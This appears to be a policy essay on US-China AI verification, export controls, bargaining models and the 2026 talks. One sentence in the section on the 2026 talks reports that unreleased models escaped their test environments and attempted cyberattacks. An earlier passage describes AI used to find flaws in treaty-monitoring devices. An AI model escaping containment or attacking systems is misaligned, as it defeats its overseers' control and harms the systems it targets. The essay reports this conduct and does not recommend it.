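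Repeating a large model's work takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes giving such a chip the question but not the operator's recorded answer. A small, simple computer that its owner trusts then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. A compromised chip could still give a wrong answer, but it would have to do the calculation to give the right one. But if all three parties used chips with the same flaw, the comparison might not reveal it.

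### AI that helps a cheater

More capable AI could undermine several of these checks at once. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A state could use a similar model to look for flaws in the monitoring devices, and could test attacks on copies first. AI that replaced engineers would also leave fewer people who might report a secret project or reveal it by mistake in an interview.

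Defenders could use the same AI to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. They could also make the monitoring devices so simple that they have almost no software to attack, or prove mathematically that the software does what it should. Baker and colleagues suggest training AIs that work as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers.

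If the operator must keep its records, inspectors can also re-examine them later with better tools, so a cheater has to fool future inspectors as well as present ones. This should deter a government that fears later exposure, but it would do much less to deter one that expects a single secret run to give it a decisive advantage before anyone checks.

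## Whether export controls help or hinder an agreement

Better inspections make cheating harder, but both governments must still want an agreement. Export controls affect how much each wants one, because they change what it can expect if talks fail. Some experts think tighter controls would push China towards a deal, and others think they would drive it away.

### What each side needs from a deal

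A government will sign only if it expects to do at least as well as it would without a deal. Suppose that leadership in AI is worth 100 points and that a deal divides those points safely between the two countries. Without a deal they race, and the winner gets all 100. There is also a 30% chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. For each country:

**value of racing = 100 × chance of winning × (1 − chance of disaster)**

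An equal deal gives each side 50 points. The table compares it with racing under looser and tighter export controls:

| | US chance of winning | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Who accepts an equal deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 60% | 42 | 28 | Both |
| Tighter controls | 80% | 56 | 14 | Only China |

Tighter export controls make China more willing to sign an equal deal, because it would gain 36 points from signing instead of 22. But the United States would then lose 6 points by signing, so no equal deal would benefit both countries.

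An unequal deal could still work, because both countries would do better with a split of 80 points for the United States and 20 for China than by racing. A freeze on present chip stocks would be roughly such a deal, since it would preserve the American lead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a longer lead makes the United States more willing to pause, and a leader that pauses can still go on to win. Tighter controls therefore mainly reduce the chances of agreements that would erase the lead, and much of the dispute is about whether China would ever accept an agreement that preserved it.

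The result in this example depends on how likely leaders think a disaster is and how bad they think it would be. With an 80% chance of winning the race, the United States would accept an equal deal if it put the risk of disaster at 37.5% or more. It would also accept at a 30% risk if it thought a disaster would be at least 20 points worse than losing. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each state.

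Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If Washington puts its chance of winning at 80% and Beijing puts its own at 65%, Washington will demand at least 56 points and Beijing at least 45.5, a total of 101.5 when only 100 are available. Forecasts of Chinese chip production differ so much that both governments could easily be this optimistic.

### Pressure first

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, wants to combine talks with much tighter export controls. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, he estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States. He argues that as long as Chinese leaders think they can close that gap, they will not accept limits that would stop them.

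McGuire bases this partly on the two governments' AI talks in 2024, to which the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He would therefore keep export controls off the agenda and close the remaining loopholes, including smuggling, cloud rental and legal chip sales. He thinks this could extend the US lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects that a Chinese government that felt threatened by American AI would then welcome even modest limits on it. China would also comply with the agreement, he argues, for fear that the US would use its superior models to detect any cheating.

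Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research firm's note from 2 December 2026, estimates how far policy could change the gap in compute. In its transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent US chips through large American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, it ends H200 sales and enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access:

| US compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
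|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict policy | 12 | 17 | 5 |

These estimates make an 18-month lead look optimistic. Rhodium finds that the strict policy would double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By the lag formula, if effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, doubling the gap adds about two months to the lead. Adding ten months would require the gap to grow 26-fold, or eightfold if effective compute grew only twelvefold a year. The formula leaves out the slower growth of a country cut off from new chips, which would lengthen the lead, as would better defences against distillation. But these effects would have to be large for the lead to reach 18 months.

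The pressure might also fade if Chinese chipmaking grows quickly. In that case, even the strict policy would leave the United States with only five times China's compute in 2030, a smaller lead than it has today. A Chinese government that expected such growth would have good reason to delay an agreement.

McGuire explains why China would want limits on American AI if it were two years behind, but not why the United States would still accept them. Supporters of tighter controls can reply that a long lead makes it easier for the United States to slow down. In a May 2026 policy memo described by the news site Domino Theory, Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Rhodium attributes to Anthropic and many supporters of controls the similar argument that the United States can risk slowing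 its own development only if China slows too. On this view, export controls would partly replace an agreement, because Washington could set the pace of AI development without Beijing's consent.

In *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to a Soviet lead in missiles that Americans feared in the late 1950s but that turned out not to exist. If Vagle is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without first tightening its export controls.

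Domestic politics could also make Washington more willing to make a deal. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. That does not mean they would support an equal deal with China.

### Relaxing the controls to build trust

Those who would relax the controls argue that a deal needs both leverage and trust, and that the United States already has plenty of leverage. It would keep its economy, its alliances and its lead in AI even if it sold China more chips. Chinese trust in American intentions is much scarcer, and each new restriction reduces it. Chinese leaders also think of the century after the First Opium War as a time when stronger powers exploited a technologically backward China, so they are unlikely to sign an agreement that keeps their country behind.

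The bargaining model supports part of this argument. If China will accept only an equal deal, relaxing the controls reduces what the United States gives up by agreeing to one. In the example, relaxing them lowers the value of racing to the United States from 56 points back to 42, which makes the equal deal possible again.

Defenders of the controls reply that a country should give up its leverage only as part of an agreement. If China could already buy all the chips it wanted, it would have less to gain from signing. They add that the controls have already done most of their diplomatic damage, and that easing them would not restore the trust lost since 2022. But trust can partly recover. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, and by 2000 the United States had granted China permanent normal trade relations.

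The two sides also disagree about whether AI chips are more like fighter jets or oil. It is normal to refuse to sell fighter jets to a rival. But whole economies depend on oil, not just armies, so if chips are more like oil, Beijing can reasonably see a refusal to sell them as a hostile act.

Some foreign-policy experts hold milder versions of this position. Domino Theory quotes Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group, who thinks that portraying Chinese AI as a product of theft and loopholes will make technical talks on safety harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the controls "an act of aggression" and suggests loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. His proposal avoids the usual objection because China would have to agree to the pact in return.

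The H200 decision of December 2025 is the closest thing to a test of this question, but a poor one. The United States eased a major restriction, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that President Trump did not seem to have received anything in return. China then held up most of the chips. The two governments agreed to AI talks five months after the decision, but they had already reached a trade truce about six weeks before it, so the chip sales may have had little to do with the talks.

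### Throttling as a bargaining threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) agree that China will reject any deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to use the threat of throttling China's progress to obtain limits on both countries. China's public position fits their premise, since its state television has demanded that any rules bind American companies equally.

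A threat to restrict chip exports unless China agrees to a deal could improve the odds of an agreement more than controls that stay in place whatever China does. The threat makes refusing worse for China, which can expect relief if it agrees. It may also work without the United States having to carry it out, which would spare American chip companies some lost sales.

But Chinese leaders must also believe that the United States will not throttle China if they agree to the deal. Suppose throttling would raise the US chance of winning from 60% to 80%. In the earlier example, the United States would then get 56 points from racing and only 50 from the equal deal it had offered, so it would do better to throttle China even after China agreed. A Chinese leader who saw this would have little reason to sign. The plan works only if American leaders fear disaster enough to prefer the deal, or bind themselves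 in a way they cannot easily undo.

China can make threats too. In 2025 the United States suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies partly because of China's rare-earth restrictions, and China could respond to throttling in the same way.

### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

The best-known case of pressure followed by an agreement began in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed SS-20 missiles that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO announced that it would place 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983, and offered to negotiate limits on both sides' weapons. Talks opened in 1981. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out.

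The two sides resumed talks in March 1985, the month that Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and inspectors from each country had watched the other destroy its missiles.

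Pressure did not prevent that agreement and probably helped, because the American missiles gave NATO something to trade. But Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, so another Soviet leader might have responded differently. The treaty also came eight years after the threat, and those years included one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. Leads in AI last months, and Rhodium's forecasts suggest that the American advantage in compute could shrink in well under eight years.

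NATO's approach also differed from US chip policy in two ways. NATO announced from the start that it would limit its deployment if the Soviet Union limited its own missiles, whereas Washington has never published terms for lifting the chip controls. NATO was also catching up in this class of weapon, and the treaty left both sides with none. McGuire wants the United States to extend a lead and then negotiate from it, which is closer to the Baruch Plan.

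Earlier nuclear agreements give some support to both camps. McGuire points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States then had six or seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so a large gap did not prevent agreements on testing and communication. But the two countries did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based launchers. If AI follows the same pattern, the present gap would allow hotlines and safety talks but make a cap on chips much harder to agree on.

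Beijing may not want to follow the Soviet example. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists believe that Moscow's concessions in arms control contributed to its decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that someone in Beijing replied "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" when its writer mentioned US–Soviet nuclear coordination.

### The talks of 2026

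Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a dialogue on AI. According to Domino Theory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would develop best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. He doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China had the lead that the United States has. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that the dialogue should help AI contribute to human progress and the common welfare. The White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

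Calls for a slowdown increased in September. Goldstein and Salib report that unreleased models inside leading companies had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, and that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for slower development. The Center for American Progress urged both governments to use their September talks to explore pacing and identify which safety concerns were urgent.

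Officials discussed AI alongside trade just before Xi's visit to Washington, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. At the summit itself, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. Both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither statement mentions a limit on chips or training. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls it AI throughout.

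Neither government has explained what would count as an incident (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Nor have they said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Trump, however, said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

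In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres and chip resale. Rhodium reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, so Bessent's department was behind both the talks and the new restrictions. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that China promised "necessary measures" in response.

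Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than their governments' 2024 understanding, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire had predicted that the two countries would not accept such a restriction beyond nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, they have now accepted one in principle, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

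| What the two sides announced or discussed | What it requires | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Meetings to exchange views | Whether the meetings take place |
| Incident channel | A way to send alerts, with no public threshold | Whether an alert arrives, but not whether the sender withheld others |
| Exchanges on model testing | Sharing of methods, as Bessent expected | Only what the other government chooses to share |
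| Humans in major military decisions | A human role that neither side has defined | Almost nothing without access to command systems |

None of these would slow a training run or reveal a hidden chip, but an alert could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. They also resemble the early steps in the plan by Scher and colleagues, which puts secure lines and exchanges of information before any binding limits.

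The November events provide a little evidence about the effect of export controls. The new rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting or the understanding on military AI, so tighter controls and modest cooperation can coexist for at least a few days. The rule also led to no visible Chinese concession on AI development. But both leaders had other reasons to keep talking, including trade and the war with Iran, and China may respond further.

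### What the two sides could exchange

A deal on compute would probably have to include something that China wants and cannot easily make. The United States could offer chips, memory or access to overseas data centres, and ask for inspections in return. Such an exchange is hard to enforce, because each side could stop cooperating after getting what it wanted:

| Concession | Who makes it | How quickly it could end | What the other side would keep |
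|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for AI chips | United States | At once, for chips not yet shipped | Delivered chips, for several years |
| Access to overseas data centres | United States | Almost at once | Models already trained there |
| Licences for rare earths | China | At once, for future shipments | Stockpiles |
| Inspections | Both | At once | Knowledge of the sites visited |

Licensing chips in small instalments would reduce the risk. Suppose Washington licensed chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s each month, as long as inspectors had found every earlier batch where it should be. If China expelled the inspectors after six months, it would keep 300,000 H100-equivalents, adding about 15% to the roughly 2 million now on its territory. By the lag formula, with effective compute growing fiftyfold a year, that would shorten the American lead by about two weeks (ln 1.15 ÷ ln 50 ≈ 0.036 years).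 The United States could probably tolerate this loss. But a gain of two weeks might not persuade China to open its data centres, particularly since it has turned away chips offered without inspections.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests pegging the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own. The United States would aim for a fixed advantage in compute instead of the largest possible one. This would make policy more predictable for both sides, but the United States would have to limit the number of chips as well as their quality. China might also object to a formula designed to keep it behind.

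China has good reason to doubt American promises. In 2025, Washington stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again and then approved the H200. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can leave it just as easily. China was a party to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

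Washington has similar doubts about Beijing. After the 2025 truce, the White House announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths (*President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*, 2025). Ten months later, the White House was still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). China may have broken its promise, or the two governments may never have agreed on what it meant. An agreement on chips would need published figures and dates to prevent the same dispute.

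So far the two governments have dealt with their distrust by making short-term promises. Washington suspended its affiliates rule only until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Short terms limit what either side can lose if the other cheats, but few governments would open secret sites or scrap chips in return for a two-month promise.

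The defence bill that Congress was close to passing in early December would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would make an American threat to withhold those chips more believable, because the president could not give in to pressure from Beijing or Nvidia. But he also could not offer them in return for inspections until about the middle of 2028, unless Congress changed the law.
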